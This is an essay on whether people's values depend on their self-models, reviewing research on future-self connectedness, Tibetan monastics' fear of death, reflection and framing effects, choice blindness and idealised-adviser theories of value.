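Suppose a woman can have $100 now or $150 in a year, and she multiplies the value of anything she will receive in a year by her connectedness to her future self. If her connectedness is 0.8, the later payment is worth $120 to her and she waits. If it falls to 0.6, the later payment is worth $90 and she takes the $100. Now suppose she can keep a dollar due in a year or give it to charity, and a dollar for the charity is worth 70 cents to her. She keeps the dollar when her connectedness is 0.8 and gives it away when it is 0.6. She cares about the charity as much as before, but she now values her own future dollar at only 60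 cents.

This also helps explain some evidence that seems to conflict with *Selfless giving*. *Imagining the Future Aged Self Reduces Ageism* cites research in which people who felt closer to their future selves were more ethical and generous, and in which people cheated less after meeting an aged version of themselves in virtual reality. Someone who cheats usually gains today and risks trouble for her future self, so if she cares less about that self, she again has less reason to be honest now. Feeling disconnected from the future self should make people generous only when that self would otherwise have had the money.

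The woman with the savings moved 20 units from her old age to charity when she thought of herself as someone who would change. If the adviser had also offered her a holiday this summer, she might have spent the 20 units on that instead, so he shouldn't conclude from her answer that thinking about change made her more altruistic.

A student who reads that graduation will transform her may not have changed her values. She has learned something, or thinks she has, about what will happen to her. She may always have cared about her future self in proportion to how much of her present self would survive, and now expects less of it to survive. Different groups read opposite accounts of the same research question, so many participants probably came away overestimating how much people change. It would be worth telling them this and letting them choose again. Someone who had been impatient only because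 it was hard to imagine finding ten reasons would probably want to change her answer.

### Replications

The donation experiments come from one team and had only 35 to 40 people in each condition. Study 3 replicated the main result of Study 2 with different participants, which is encouraging, but both effects could easily be smaller than reported.

More researchers have studied patience. *Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting*, a systematic review, found that 10 of 11 experiments designed to strengthen people's connection to the future or their future self made them more patient. However, these include Bartels and Urminsky's experiments, and some of the others changed more than connectedness. In one, people who wanted to lose weight saw a slimmer version of themselves in virtual reality, which might make anyone more determined. Reviews can also miss experiments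 that found no effect and were never published. Most of the main p-values in Bartels and Urminsky's paper lie between 0.01 and 0.05, which is another reason to expect a smaller effect in larger samples.

Related methods have done worse in stricter tests. *Letters to our Future Selves?* reports two preregistered replications of experiments in which people wrote to their future selves, and the results cast doubt on the claim that such letters make people less inclined to break the law or take risks with investments. The dissertation *Continuity with Future Selves in Delinquent, Financial, and Health-Related Decision Making* concludes from four studies that short writing tasks don't reliably change how people think about the future. One task did make distant future selves more vivid (d = 0.41), but it didn't change how much people generally thought about the future. These failures don't directly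 contradict the 2011 results, because a letter is different from a passage claiming that identity is stable.

FORRT's *To Know and to Care* records a failed replication of a later paper by Bartels and Urminsky, published in 2015. In the 2026 replication, as in earlier research, people were less willing to buy something when reminded of what else they could do with the money. But contrary to the 2015 paper, the reminder worked equally well however connected they felt to their future selves. The replication tested a different prediction from the one about patience, but both came from the same theory.

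People who expect to change are probably a little less patient, at least when an experimenter has just drawn their attention to that expectation. The effect on generosity is less certain. Parfit might not have expected a large effect on either over a single year, because he thought a person's links to their self next year are not much weaker than their links to their self tomorrow.

### Monks who deny the self and fear its end

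None of these experiments tested the first step of Parfit's argument. Participants read that their personalities would change, which someone who believes in an immortal soul can accept. In a review of how people think about identity, Urminsky and Bartels discuss a related distinction between being the same person and being a similar one. To find out what happens when people reject the idea of a lasting self, researchers need participants who have studied arguments against it for years.

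Tibetan Buddhist monasteries teach that the self is an illusion and that fear of death depends on this illusion. In *Death and the Self* (2018), Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues therefore expected monks and nuns to fear death less and to be more generous. They surveyed Tibetan monastics in India, lay Tibetans, Bhutanese Buddhists, Indian Hindus and Americans. They also asked 30 senior Buddhist scholars how a good Buddhist ought to answer some of the questions.

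Participants rated how similar they would be to their present selves in a week, a year and five years, and whether they had a core self that stays the same throughout life. They also said whether they coped with the thought of death by reminding themselves that no self lasts anyway. The researchers measured fear of annihilation with statements, for example that dying in a year would be frightening because of "the loss and destruction of the self".

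Some participants also imagined that they had six months to live and a single dose of medicine that would give them six more. If they didn't take it, it would go to a stranger with the same disease. They made this choice ten times, with the extra time the stranger would gain ranging from a month or less to more than five years.

| Group | Connectedness (0–100) | Belief in a core self (1–7) | Copes by denying the self | Fear of annihilation (1–7) | Always keeps the medicine |
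|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tibetan monastics | 6.1 | 1.71 | 95% | 5.74 | 72.1% |
| Lay Tibetans | 49.0 | 3.11 | 45% | 3.04 | Not asked |
| Bhutanese | 52.1 | 2.99 | 75% | 3.63 | Not asked |
| Indian Hindus | 56.8 | 5.38 | 67% | 3.27 | 34.3% |
| American Christians | 78.7 (all Americans) | 5.45 (all Americans) | 0% | 3.11 | 25.7% |
| Nonreligious Americans | 78.7 (all Americans) | 5.45 (all Americans) | 9% | 3.33 | 31.2% |
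| Scholars' ideal Buddhist | Not asked | 1.53 | 90% | 2.23 | Not asked |

The monastics' answers about the self almost exactly matched what the scholars recommended. Every one of them rated their connectedness to their self five years ahead as zero. Yet they feared annihilation far more than any other group did. Nearly three-quarters would also keep six extra months of life for themselves rather than give a stranger more than five years, even though, by their own ratings, the person living those months would have little in common with them.

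The monastics' unusual fear was specifically about the end of the self, the fear their doctrine is supposed to relieve. On the full scale, which also covered fears such as punishment in an afterlife and the effect on one's family, their overall scores were higher than those of the Hindus but not significantly different from those of the other lay groups.

### A doctrine professed and a self-model used

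The result is unlikely to be a fluke. The researchers surveyed monastics at two monasteries, 300 on the questions about fear and 240 on the question about medicine, and the two results were consistent.

The monastics might have been more honest than everyone else about keeping the medicine. Nichols and colleagues can't rule this out, but see no reason to think that Hindus and both groups of Americans were all less honest. Monastics might also think they would do more good with six months than a randomly chosen stranger would with five years. That could explain why they would keep the medicine, but not why they feared annihilation.

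Another possibility is that the fear came first. These people weren't randomly assigned to a monastery, and someone who is terrified of ceasing to exist has more reason than most to study a doctrine that is supposed to relieve that fear. The 95% who said they used the doctrine to cope with death may have needed it more than other people did. A survey at a single point in time can't show how afraid they would have been without it.

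Nichols and colleagues prefer an explanation based on memory. When a monk remembers an event from his childhood, it seems to him that he was there, whatever he believes about the self, and when he imagines next year, it seems that he will be there. They cite the autobiography of the Tibetan saint Milarepa, who describes finding his mother's bones in a heap of rags and being overcome with grief, and writes about this as something that happened to him.

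On this account, the doctrine does not change the feeling of being one person throughout life, but it weakens the belief that the same person continues after death. Christians and Hindus expect a soul to survive. The monastics still feel like lasting selves but expect those selves to end, so they have more to fear. This would explain why they were more afraid than others.

The monastics believed in life after death as much as the other religious groups did, which seems to count against this explanation. But a monk can believe in rebirth without believing that he will be the one reborn, and the survey didn't ask about that. The explanation also fits the nonreligious Americans poorly. They presumably feel like lasting selves, and many of them expect death to be the end, yet they were no more afraid of annihilation than the Christians were.

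The self-model a person uses can differ from the one they profess. The monastics professed that nothing in them lasts, but most seem to have assumed that something does when they thought about death and medicine. Parfit noticed a milder version of this in himself. He was convinced by his own arguments "at the intellectual or reflective level", but expected always to have doubts at some other level. He compared this to feeling afraid when looking down from a skyscraper window while knowing he was in no danger. He could "stun" his concern for his future by going over his arguments, but the concern soon revived.

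Buddhist philosophers make a similar distinction. They say reflection can remove a belief in the self that comes from philosophy or religion, but only prolonged meditation can remove the innate sense of self. None of the monastics in the study were long-term meditators, so it tested the effect of the doctrine rather than of prolonged meditation. The awakened meditators Byrnes describes might answer differently, though they too kept many of their ordinary ambitions.

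To find out which self-model someone uses, an interviewer would do better to avoid the word "self". She could ask a monk whether he is still ashamed of something he stole as a boy, or what he is doing this year to prepare for old age. His answers would still only be reports, like the answers about the medicine, which nobody actually had to give up. Nichols and colleagues recommend measuring what people do, and comparing how monastics treat a stranger with how they treat a fellow Buddhist.

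Professing a self-model is different from using it, which may also explain why the monastics and the American students seem to contradict each other. Students who had just read that people change became more generous, while monastics who denied any lasting self were less generous than other groups. The students were thinking about a familiar kind of change, since people often see friends change after university, and they could apply the idea immediately to a small sum of money. The monastics were asked about the end of their lives. It would help to give both groups the same task, for example by asking monastics to divide a bonus due in a year.

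### Johnston's reply

The philosopher Mark Johnston thinks Parfit misunderstood what ordinary self-concern depends on. In *Human Concerns without Superlative Selves* (1997), he agrees that there are no souls or other "superlative" selves, but denies that people ever needed them as a reason to care about their own futures. He argues that people care about themselves, their friends and their families directly, without first working out a theory of what a friend is, so they needn't stop caring when a philosopher refutes such a theory. *Johnston versus Johnston* (Kowalczyk 2022) describes this debate as one about the place of ordinary concerns in a naturalistic world.

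Johnston also argues that Parfit's reasoning would imply that nothing matters. If survival matters only as much as the smaller facts it consists of, the same should be true of everything else. A friendship or a symphony ultimately consists of the movements of particles, and nobody cares about those for their own sake. Johnston thinks that links of memory and character instead matter because they make up the life of a person we care about. He allows that a man whose brain was about to be divided could reasonably care about both of the resulting people, but thinks such a strange exception shouldn't change what matters in ordinary life.

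If Johnston is right, the objection that all parts of a person's future are equally theirs is strong again, and the argument for caring less about old age is much weaker. Parfit saw part of this difficulty. He considered an Extreme Claim, that without a further fact nobody has any reason for special concern about their own future, and a Moderate Claim, that psychological links are enough reason for such concern. He thought both were defensible and knew of no argument that would decide between them. So two careful people could agree on all the facts about what a self is and still disagree about how much to care about their own futures.

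No survey can test Johnston's claim about justification, but his reply also suggests that people's concern for themselves should stay much the same when their theory of the self changes. The monastics partly fit this prediction. They firmly rejected the lasting self and still cared about their own survival. However, they feared annihilation more than other people did, which Johnston's view doesn't explain.

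The American results also provide some support. Christians and nonreligious people didn't differ significantly in their fear of annihilation or in how readily they gave up the medicine, although only the Christians belong to a tradition that teaches the soul survives death. But the two groups believed about equally in a core self that stays the same throughout life, so their theories of the self may have been more alike than their difference in religion suggests.

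Parfit's own experience counts against Johnston's view, since he cared less about his future after changing his mind. He was only one person, though, and by his own account he remained much more concerned about his future than about a stranger's. The connectedness experiments don't bear directly on Johnston's view, because they changed how much people expected their characters to alter, not their theory of the self. Johnston can accept that people care less about someone who has changed a great deal, as often happens between old friends. A better test would have one group read Parfit's arguments against a further fact and another read an equally demanding text on a different subject, then compare how much each group saves a month later.

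The woman with the savings could accept that she will change greatly and still ask which changes should affect her pension. If she expects to lose interest in sailing, she has a good reason not to save for a boat. But she will need heating at seventy-five whatever she believes by then. Parfit would say she can rationally care somewhat less about whether that distant old woman is cold. Johnston would say the old woman is still her, and that she needs no theory of the self to keep paying into the pension.

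## Whether more reflection removes the dependence

The woman with the savings might answer her adviser within a minute, and participants in most of the experiments so far had little reason to take longer. One could object that those experiments recorded people's first thoughts, which careful reflection would correct. If so, the adviser mainly needs to give the woman time.

Some philosophers make the same reply about their own subject. Philosophers often test a theory by judging an imagined case, but experiments have found that these judgements can vary with the wording of a case or the order in which people read several. Supporters of the reply say that only careful judgements matter to philosophy and that the experiments collected hasty ones. Kneer, Colaço and colleagues (2021) call this the "reflection defense" in *On Second Thought*.

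If the reply is right, the gap between people who think of themselves differently will shrink as they think more, and with enough thought it will close. Suppose a group of women who think of themselves as daughters give their parents 50 on average, and a group who think of themselves as individuals give 20. If ten minutes' thought leads both groups to give 10 more, their answers have changed but the gap is still 30, so the result doesn't support the reply.

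### Philosophers and the runaway boxcar

If careful thought corrects the effects of wording and order, professional philosophers should be less affected by them than other people. *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015) tested this with 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects.

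Each participant judged two cases about a runaway boxcar that will kill five people. In the Switch case, someone diverts the boxcar onto a sidetrack, where it kills one person instead. The other case was either Push, in which someone pushes a hiker with a heavy backpack into the boxcar's path, or Drop, in which someone pulls a lever to drop a person into its path. Participants rated each act from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). They then chose between a safe programme and a gamble in two problems like the disease problem, one worded in terms of how many people would be saved and the other in terms of how many would die.

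Half of the participants received instructions to reflect by considering arguments against their first reaction and imagining how they would respond to a different description of the case. They had to wait 15 seconds before the question appeared, and could then take as long as they liked. They spent a median of 98 seconds on the first boxcar case, twice as long as the other half.

| Measure | One version | The other version |
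|---|---|---|
| Badness of Switch (1–7), all participants | 3.2 when it came first | 4.2 when it came second |
| Same rating for Push and Switch, all participants | 24% when Switch came first | 45% when Push came first |
| Philosophers choosing the gamble in their first problem | 32% when it counted lives saved | 79% when it counted deaths |
| Other academics choosing the gamble in their first problem | 43% when it counted lives saved | 83% when it counted deaths |

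Neither philosophical training nor the instructions to reflect detectably reduced any of these effects, although the study was large enough to detect fairly small reductions. The instructions did change some answers. Of those who received them, 39% gave both boxcar cases the same rating, compared with 54% of the others. But the order of the cases still affected both groups' ratings.

Familiarity with the problems didn't reduce the effect of order either. Order affected philosophers who claimed expertise on these problems, or said they already had a stable opinion about them, at least as much as it affected the rest. Among specialists in ethics, 26% gave both cases the same rating when Switch came first and 56% when it came second. For the other philosophers, the figures were 42% and 52%. Chance could explain the larger shift among specialists (p = 0.06), but nothing here suggests that they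 are immune to the effect.

Some of the framing effect might be reasonable. The psychologist David Mandel argues that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200" and "400 people will die" as "at least 400", which would justify different choices. Schwitzgebel and Cushman answer that experts on framing presumably know that researchers intend exact numbers. They add that if Mandel were right, the wording should matter as much in the second problem as in the first, but it mattered less in the second, and choices there moved closer to an even split.

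People probably adjusted their second answer to fit their first. Someone who has just chosen a gamble to avoid deaths may choose it again when a similar problem is described in terms of lives saved. The boxcar cases fit this explanation too, because people judged Switch more harshly after condemning Push. They apparently wanted to treat similar cases alike, but the answer they settled on depended on which case came first.

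Reflection could even spread an accidental influence if people build general principles from the cases they have judged. An earlier study by the same researchers found signs of this. The share of philosophers who endorsed the doctrine of double effect differed by 16 percentage points depending on the order of the cases. This doctrine holds that it is worse to kill someone as a means of saving others than as a side effect of saving them. The 2015 study did not repeat this result (59% endorsed the doctrine with one order and 62% with the other), but philosophers' views on a different principle, about harming someone face to face, did depend on whether they had read Push or Drop.

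### Delays, money, reasons and puzzles

A 15-second wait only mildly encourages reflection. Kneer and colleagues tried four other methods in five experiments with 1,803 online participants. They made some participants wait 40 to 60 seconds before answering, promised others double pay for the right answer, warned others that they would have to explain their answer in detail, and gave others a mathematical puzzle first to prompt analytical thinking. They compared these groups with people who just read a case and answered.

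The study used cases on which most philosophers agree but the public does not. In one, a woman reads the correct time from a station clock that has been broken for days. Most philosophers say that she doesn't know the time. In a follow-up experiment with 264 participants, those who expected double pay for the right answer were more likely than the control group to say that she does know (p = 0.004), which moved them further from the philosophers. Those who expected to give reasons moved the same way, but not significantly (p = 0.15). No other comparison found a significant effect of encouraging reflection. People who took longer without being prompted, or who said they enjoyed analytical thinking, mostly answered like everybody else.

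These experiments could have missed small effects, and agreement with philosophers is an imperfect measure of good judgement. Most of the cases concern knowledge or the meaning of names, so they are only indirect evidence about values.

One case does involve a dependence similar to a framing effect. A film company's boss adopts a profitable policy and doesn't care that it will also make the films better, in one version, or worse, in the other. Participants were much more willing to say that he knew about this side effect when the films would get worse, and none of the four methods significantly changed their answers. *Does reflection reduce the epistemic side‐effect effect?* (2026) challenges the view that this asymmetry is an error, using experiments that showed people both versions together or explained the effect to them. If it isn't an error, nobody should expect reflection to remove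 it.

Kneer and colleagues suggest that people mostly use reflection to find reasons for what they already think. The researchers expect reflection to change an answer that is wrong by the person's own standards. For example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think that the ball costs ten cents. Anyone who checks will find that the total would then be $1.20, and will give up the answer. A person who reads only one version of a framing problem has nothing to check their answer against, so they can think for a long time without finding anything wrong.

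### Defending an answer one never gave

If people use reflection to find reasons for their answers, they may also find reasons for answers that aren't theirs. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues test this by secretly changing a person's answer and asking the person to explain it. They call the failure to notice the change *choice blindness*. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* describes the first such experiment. Participants chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenters sometimes used a card trick to hand them the face they had rejected. Participants failed to notice 87% of the swaps at the time, and some explained their choice by citing features that only the rejected face had.

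The method gives people false information about themselves but not about the faces, so it changes one small part of their self-model, namely which opinions they believe are theirs.

In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements on a nine-point scale. Half rated general principles, and half rated current issues such as government surveillance of email. Some of the statements were printed on a slip of paper lightly glued to the first page. When participants folded the page over, the slip stuck to the back of the clipboard, leaving their ratings next to statements with the opposite meaning. Someone who had strongly agreed that the state should forbid mass surveillance now appeared to have strongly agreed that the state should permit it.

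The researchers then asked participants to read out and explain three of their answers, two of which had been reversed. They counted a reversal as noticed even if the participant only said afterwards that it had felt wrong, but 69% of participants still missed at least one. Three raters who did not know the original answers judged transcripts of the explanations. Counting only the explanations on which all three agreed, 53% of participants argued for the opposite of their own view at least once.

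Participants noticed more reversals of their strong answers than of their weaker ones, and politically active people noticed more reversals of answers about current issues than about general principles. But participants still missed 31.4% of the reversals of answers at the very ends of the scale. Those who said they held strong moral opinions in general noticed no more reversals than others.

Some participants may have trusted the form, since most people have ticked a wrong box before and it is reasonable to believe a page one has just filled in. But trust alone doesn't explain why they argued so readily for the other side. Many of them probably already cared about both privacy and safety, and the altered form led them to think about only one.

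### A week later

Hall and colleagues explained the trick at the end of each interview, so they could not see whether the new opinions would last. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) tested this in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*. In two experiments, with 140 and 232 participants, people rated 12 political proposals on a tablet, on a line from 0 (completely disagree) to 100 (completely agree). The tablet then showed them four of their answers, two of which it had moved to the opposite side of the line. Half of the participants only had to read out and confirm each answer, and the other half also had to explain it. Everyone rated the proposals again on paper a few minutes later and about a week later.

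Participants accepted about half of the altered answers. The table gives rough estimates, from both experiments combined, of how far they moved towards the altered side on the proposals where they had accepted the change.

| What participants did with the altered answer | A few minutes later | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed it | 20 points | 10 points |
| Confirmed and explained it | 30 points | 20 points |

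After a week, 41% of the accepted answers in the first experiment and 47% in the second were still on the opposite side of the midpoint from the original answer. For answers that the tablet had not altered, the figures were 12% and 17%. For comparison, Strandberg and colleagues cite a well-known canvassing study in which ten-minute doorstep conversations moved attitudes by around 10 points.

Explaining a false answer seems to have entrenched it, but selection may account for some of the effect. People who had to explain their answers corrected more of the altered ones (53% compared with 44% in the first experiment, and 56% compared with 46% in the second), though the difference was not significant once the analysis allowed for how strongly they felt. If people with firmer opinions made the extra corrections, those who accepted and explained a false answer would have been less committed from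 the start. When Strandberg and colleagues counted all the altered answers, corrected or not, explaining made no significant difference to how far people's views moved. Asking for reasons may therefore help some people notice a false answer while leading others to convince themselves of it.

The researchers noticed that participants often began to argue for an altered answer before backtracking and correcting it. Among participants who corrected an altered answer, those who had spent longer on it later moved slightly further towards the false position. Among those who accepted an altered answer, talking for longer was not associated with a larger shift.

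In the second experiment, participants who did better on the bat-and-ball problem and two similar puzzles, which test a tendency to think carefully, corrected more of the altered answers. This gives the natural reply some support. But once participants had accepted a false answer, their scores made no detectable difference to how far their views shifted.

Strandberg and colleagues don't think their participants were irrational. People partly learn what they think from what they have said before, so it makes sense to give some weight to a record of one's own answers. On this account, what lasted for a week may have been mainly a false belief about a past answer. Participants learned about the trick only after their final ratings, so nobody knows whether they would have stood by their new opinions. They also didn't have to act on those opinions, so the study is good evidence of a lasting change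 in reported values but did not measure motivation. The change may be shorter-lived for matters of taste. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) used faces and, according to Strandberg and colleagues, found a shift in preferences straight away but none a week later.

### Feedback that does not fit

Outside the laboratory, people more often get surprising information about themselves through feedback, such as when a manager tells a confident speaker that he is hard to follow. Reflection could lead the speaker to change his picture of himself, decide that the manager is a poor judge, or practise before his next talk.

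*When and Why the Self-Concept Changes in Response to Self-Relevant Feedback* (Brotzeller, 2026) reports six studies of how reflection affects people's response to feedback about themselves. The studies first appeared in *I Think, Therefore I Change* (Brotzeller, Spägele and Gollwitzer, 2025). Participants rated themselves in some respect, received feedback and rated themselves again. In five of the studies, with 2,422 participants, they also reported how much they had reflected. In the sixth, with 1,149 participants, some answered prompts that encouraged them to reflect, and others did a demanding task that made reflection difficult. The results suggest that reflecting on feedback that doesn't fit their view of themselves leads people to change that view.

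Reflection made a difference here but almost none in Kneer and colleagues' experiments, perhaps because the feedback here gave people something new to compare their first answer with. Whether the change is an improvement depends on the accuracy of the feedback. Someone who thinks hard about an unfair appraisal may end up with a less accurate picture of herself than someone who forgets about it. In other studies in the dissertation, people changed their self-ratings more after negative feedback than after positive, although most earlier research had found the opposite.

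The sixth study compared encouraging reflection with distracting people, so it can't show how much difference extra reflection makes beyond the reflection people would do anyway. The effect may also be weaker over longer periods. Brotzeller cites a study lasting several months in which reflection was relevant to changes in how people saw themselves on only one of five broad personality traits.

People who rate themselves, get feedback and rate themselves again could easily guess that the researchers expect a change and report one for that reason, which psychologists call a *demand effect*. Brotzeller and Gollwitzer looked for this effect in two studies with 957 participants. In the first, they told one group that the researchers expected self-ratings to change, another that they expected no change, and a third nothing. In the second, they told participants either that a bigger mismatch between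 self-ratings and feedback should produce a bigger change or that the size of the mismatch shouldn't matter. Demand effects occurred under some conditions but did not account for all of the change, so at least some participants had sincerely changed how they saw themselves. This doesn't show that their values changed, since the speaker who learns that he is hard to follow may care about speaking well as much as before.

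### People who revise conflicting choices

The best evidence that reflection corrects answers comes from economics. The students in Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball's retirement study removed most of the conflicts in their choices, but they may have done so because they sensed that they were expected to. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, partly addressed this worry by first asking participants which rules they wanted their choices between gambles to follow. When participants later broke a rule they had picked, they could reconsider. Many kept the rule and changed their choices.

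Besides having extra time, these participants could see two of their own decisions side by side, and the two conflicted under a standard they accepted. The philosophers who spent 98 seconds on a boxcar case also had the time, but they had no sign that the order of the cases had influenced them.

Reflection therefore seems to correct mistakes that people can check against something they already accept, such as arithmetic, a rule they endorse or a firm opinion they remember holding. It does little about influences that people can't detect in their answers, such as the wording or order of the questions. It may also entrench a false starting point when people mistake it for their own view and spend the time defending it.

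More reflection is more likely to correct an arithmetical mistake than to remove the influence of a self-model, which is more like the influence of wording. If the woman with the savings thinks for longer as a daughter, she will notice if her three figures add up to more than 100. But she will probably also remember more of what her parents have done for her and become surer of the 50. If she spent that time thinking about her pension instead, she might become surer of the 20. Her adviser would do better to show her both divisions, with the reasons she gave for each, than to give her more time with one of them. He should show them together, because she may otherwise adjust the second to fit the first.

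### Minutes and months

Reflection in these experiments lasted minutes at most. Kneer and colleagues imposed delays of no more than a minute, and Strandberg and colleagues' participants spent an average of 93 seconds giving reasons. A woman deciding how to support her parents might think about it for months, argue with her sister and see how she feels after sending the first payment. She would encounter many more facts and objections, some from people who don't share her picture of herself.

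The philosopher Antti Kauppinen, who defends reflection, argues that careful judgement requires a dialogue in which someone varies the examples, draws out implications and offers other interpretations. Kneer and colleagues object that philosophers seldom do all this before judging a case. That is a fair objection to a claim about how philosophers work, but it doesn't show that such a dialogue wouldn't help someone with her savings. The boxcar study comes closest to testing longer reflection, because many of the philosophers in it had known the problem for years. The order of the cases still affected their answers, though they had probably spent those years looking for a theory of the cases rather than for influences on their own judgements.

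None of these experiments manipulated a self-model like the daughter's and then measured whether reflection reduced its effect. Researchers could do this by randomly assigning people to think of themselves as family members or as individuals before they divide some real savings. Some would answer at once, some would take a month, and some would divide the savings under both self-models and look at both divisions before giving a final answer. If the people who took a month gave similar answers whichever self-model they started with, that would support the natural reply. If only the people who saw both divisions gave similar answers, that would suggest that comparing the divisions matters more than taking time.

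## Whether idealised reflection can single out one set of values

A month is a short time to think, and after it the woman with the savings would still not know how long she will live or what it is like to be seventy-five. Philosophers have therefore asked what people would endorse if they could reflect without such limits. An *idealisation* is the set of improvements they imagine, such as more information, more time and fewer errors. If the woman would divide her savings the same way under ideal conditions whichever picture of herself she used, her three answers would differ only because of the limits of ordinary thinking.

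### The informed adviser

Peter Railton gave a well-known version of this idea in a 1986 paper on moral realism. He imagines a traveller called Lonnie who feels ill in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated but doesn't know it, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus is an idealised Lonnie who has complete and vivid knowledge of Lonnie's body, mind and circumstances, and makes no mistakes about means and ends. He would want Lonnie to want clear fluids instead. On Railton's account, something is good for a person if it would satisfy a want that a version of them with this knowledge and rationality would want them to have.

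Lonnie-Plus has to say what he would want if he were in Lonnie's position, not what he wants for himself. Since he already knows everything, he has no use for more information, but he may still want Lonnie to look for some. Reviewing related work by Michael Smith, Lee Overton distinguishes between treating one's better self as an adviser and treating it as an example. Suppose a man with a bad temper is arguing with his brother. A perfectly calm version of him would stay and talk, so if the man follows that example, he should stay. But the calm version might advise him to leave the room, because the man himself isn't calm.

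Accounts like this attract people who doubt that values exist independently of us, because they explain how someone can be wrong about what to value without treating value as a further feature of the world. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, long drawn to such a view, imagines a man who wants his new puppy to be happy, but the puppy is a robot with no feelings, and the man would stop caring about its happiness if he knew. He also imagines a woman who is passionate about a cause but would reject her passion if she knew it came from wanting to impress a friend. Both people are mistaken by standards that are in some sense their own. Railton, however, is a realist. He thinks that facts about Lonnie's body and tastes make the fluids good for Lonnie, and that Lonnie-Plus's wish merely reflects those facts.

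### An argument from self-models

If people's considered answers depend on how they picture themselves, the same might be true of their informed advisers. This suggests an argument:

1. A person's reflective values are what they would endorse under idealised reflection.
2. Anyone who reflects on what to care about uses some self-model.
3. Different admissible self-models would lead the same person to endorse different things, even under ideal conditions.
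4. No value-neutral standard picks out one of these self-models.
5. So no unique set of reflective values exists.

"Admissible" here means that the self-model contains no mistake that the idealisation would correct. For the woman with the savings, the argument implies that one informed version of her might recommend 70/20/10, another 50/20/30 and a third 40/50/10, and that she could not show which one she should follow. She may still have reflective values, because the three versions might agree about a great deal.

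### Why idealise at all?

David Enoch challenged the first premise in *Why Idealize?* (2005). Someone who wants to know the time has a good reason to charge their watch's battery, because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch determined the time, it could never be slow, so charging it would not make it more accurate. Similarly, if a person's endorsement determines what is good for them, Enoch sees no reason to improve the conditions in which they give it. Anyone who wants to improve them seems to assume that there is already a right answer to find.

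Idealised accounts fit our judgements about particular cases better than accounts based on what people actually want. Enoch doesn't think this is enough, since a philosopher could construct any number of theories to fit the same judgements. Sobel (2009) replies in *Subjectivism and Idealization* that information ensures that a desire is for the option as it really is. For example, a woman may desperately want to marry her high-school sweetheart without realising that they are incompatible, so she wants an imagined marriage that she couldn't actually have.

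Sobel compares idealisation to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The experimenters might clean the taster's palate between flavours and vary the order, in case toothpaste affects the first taste. They do this to give the taster an accurate impression of each flavour, and they needn't assume that one flavour is best regardless of what the taster likes. Enoch has since defended his objection in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

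Sobel's reply is convincing, but it justifies only part of what people hope idealisation will do. It gives the woman's adviser a reason to make sure she knows what a cold flat is like at seventy-five and how relieved her mother would be to have help with the heating, but not to have her consider these facts as an individual rather than as a daughter, unless one of those self-models misleads her about the options. The woman has no neutral state to return to between thinking as a daughter and thinking as an individual, whereas a taster can rinse her mouth with water between flavours.

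Rejecting the first premise wouldn't remove the problem either. If her good depends on what she actually wants, her self-model may already affect what she wants. If values exist independently of her, there may be a right way to divide the savings, but she could still endorse different divisions under different self-models. She would then need some other way to find out which division was right.

### Holding every self-model at once

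The second premise might not apply to the informed adviser if the adviser used all of the woman's self-models together. Similarly, accounts like Railton's seem to need an adviser who knows what every possible life would be like. David Velleman, Sobel, Connie Rosati and Don Loeb all questioned whether anyone could know this.

Sobel's example is a first kiss. An adviser who tried out many possible first kisses would soon be unable to experience one as a first kiss. In *Against utilitarianism*, the writer Gwern summarises Sobel's 1994 paper on the problem and discusses an adviser who forgets each life before trying the next. This adviser could experience each kiss as a first, but could end up with a series of conflicting verdicts, each from inside a different life, and would need some way of combining them.

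The difficulty Rosati raises is closer to the problem with self-models. Norlin (1995) explains in a review of her work that choosing a life, unlike eating liquorice ice cream, can change what a person is able to appreciate. Someone choosing between a life of sympathy for others and a life of determined insensitivity is also choosing whether to develop certain feelings or stifle them. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives would have to be so adaptable that they had no personality left to base a preference on.

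Norlin objects that Rosati shows only that such an adviser is very hard to imagine, and that the problem affects only accounts that require the adviser to know everything. An adviser who knew only what the person is capable of knowing could keep the person's own character. Gwern describes another reply, by Anton Tupa, who thinks an adviser could assess a life accurately without adopting the point of view of the person living it.

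These replies help with the knowledge the woman's adviser would need. An informed version of her could easily know that she is a daughter, that she will be old and that she will change. But to divide the 100 units, that version would still have to decide how much each of these facts should count. Giving most weight to being a daughter would amount to using the daughter's self-model. Equal weights would also reflect a particular self-model, in which every role matters equally. Few people see themselves that way; the judge whose house was burgled, for example, doesn't think that being a victim should count as much as being a judge when she decides a sentence.

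The woman could also try to leave herself out of the decision by thinking only of an old woman, a retired couple and a stranger helped by the charity, and giving the money to whoever needs it most. Some moral philosophers would recommend this. But she would then be treating it as irrelevant that the old woman is her future self and the couple are her parents, which is itself a controversial view of how much such ties should matter. The second premise therefore seems safe when a person's own interests or relationships are at stake. It is less plausible for a question like whether it is wrong to torture cats, which she can probably answer without any picture of herself.

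An adviser who managed to hold every self-model might also be too strange for the woman to trust. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with tiny mirrors computing something for which humans have no concept. This adviser says it would be a terrible mistake to create a world of happy puppies instead. The adviser may understand something precious that Carlsmith can't, or it may have become an alien that happened to start out as him. Carlsmith doubts it matters whether the adviser is strictly the same person. But he points out that we wouldn't ask a dog's galaxy-brained descendant whether to have the dog put down, and he wonders why humans should be different.

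Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, raises a similar worry with the example of David, who is miserable in a foreign city and doesn't know about a music festival near his flat. A fully informed David might be a music fan and want the actual David to go. But Zhuang finds it hard to believe that the festival would be good for the actual David if he has no feeling for music now.

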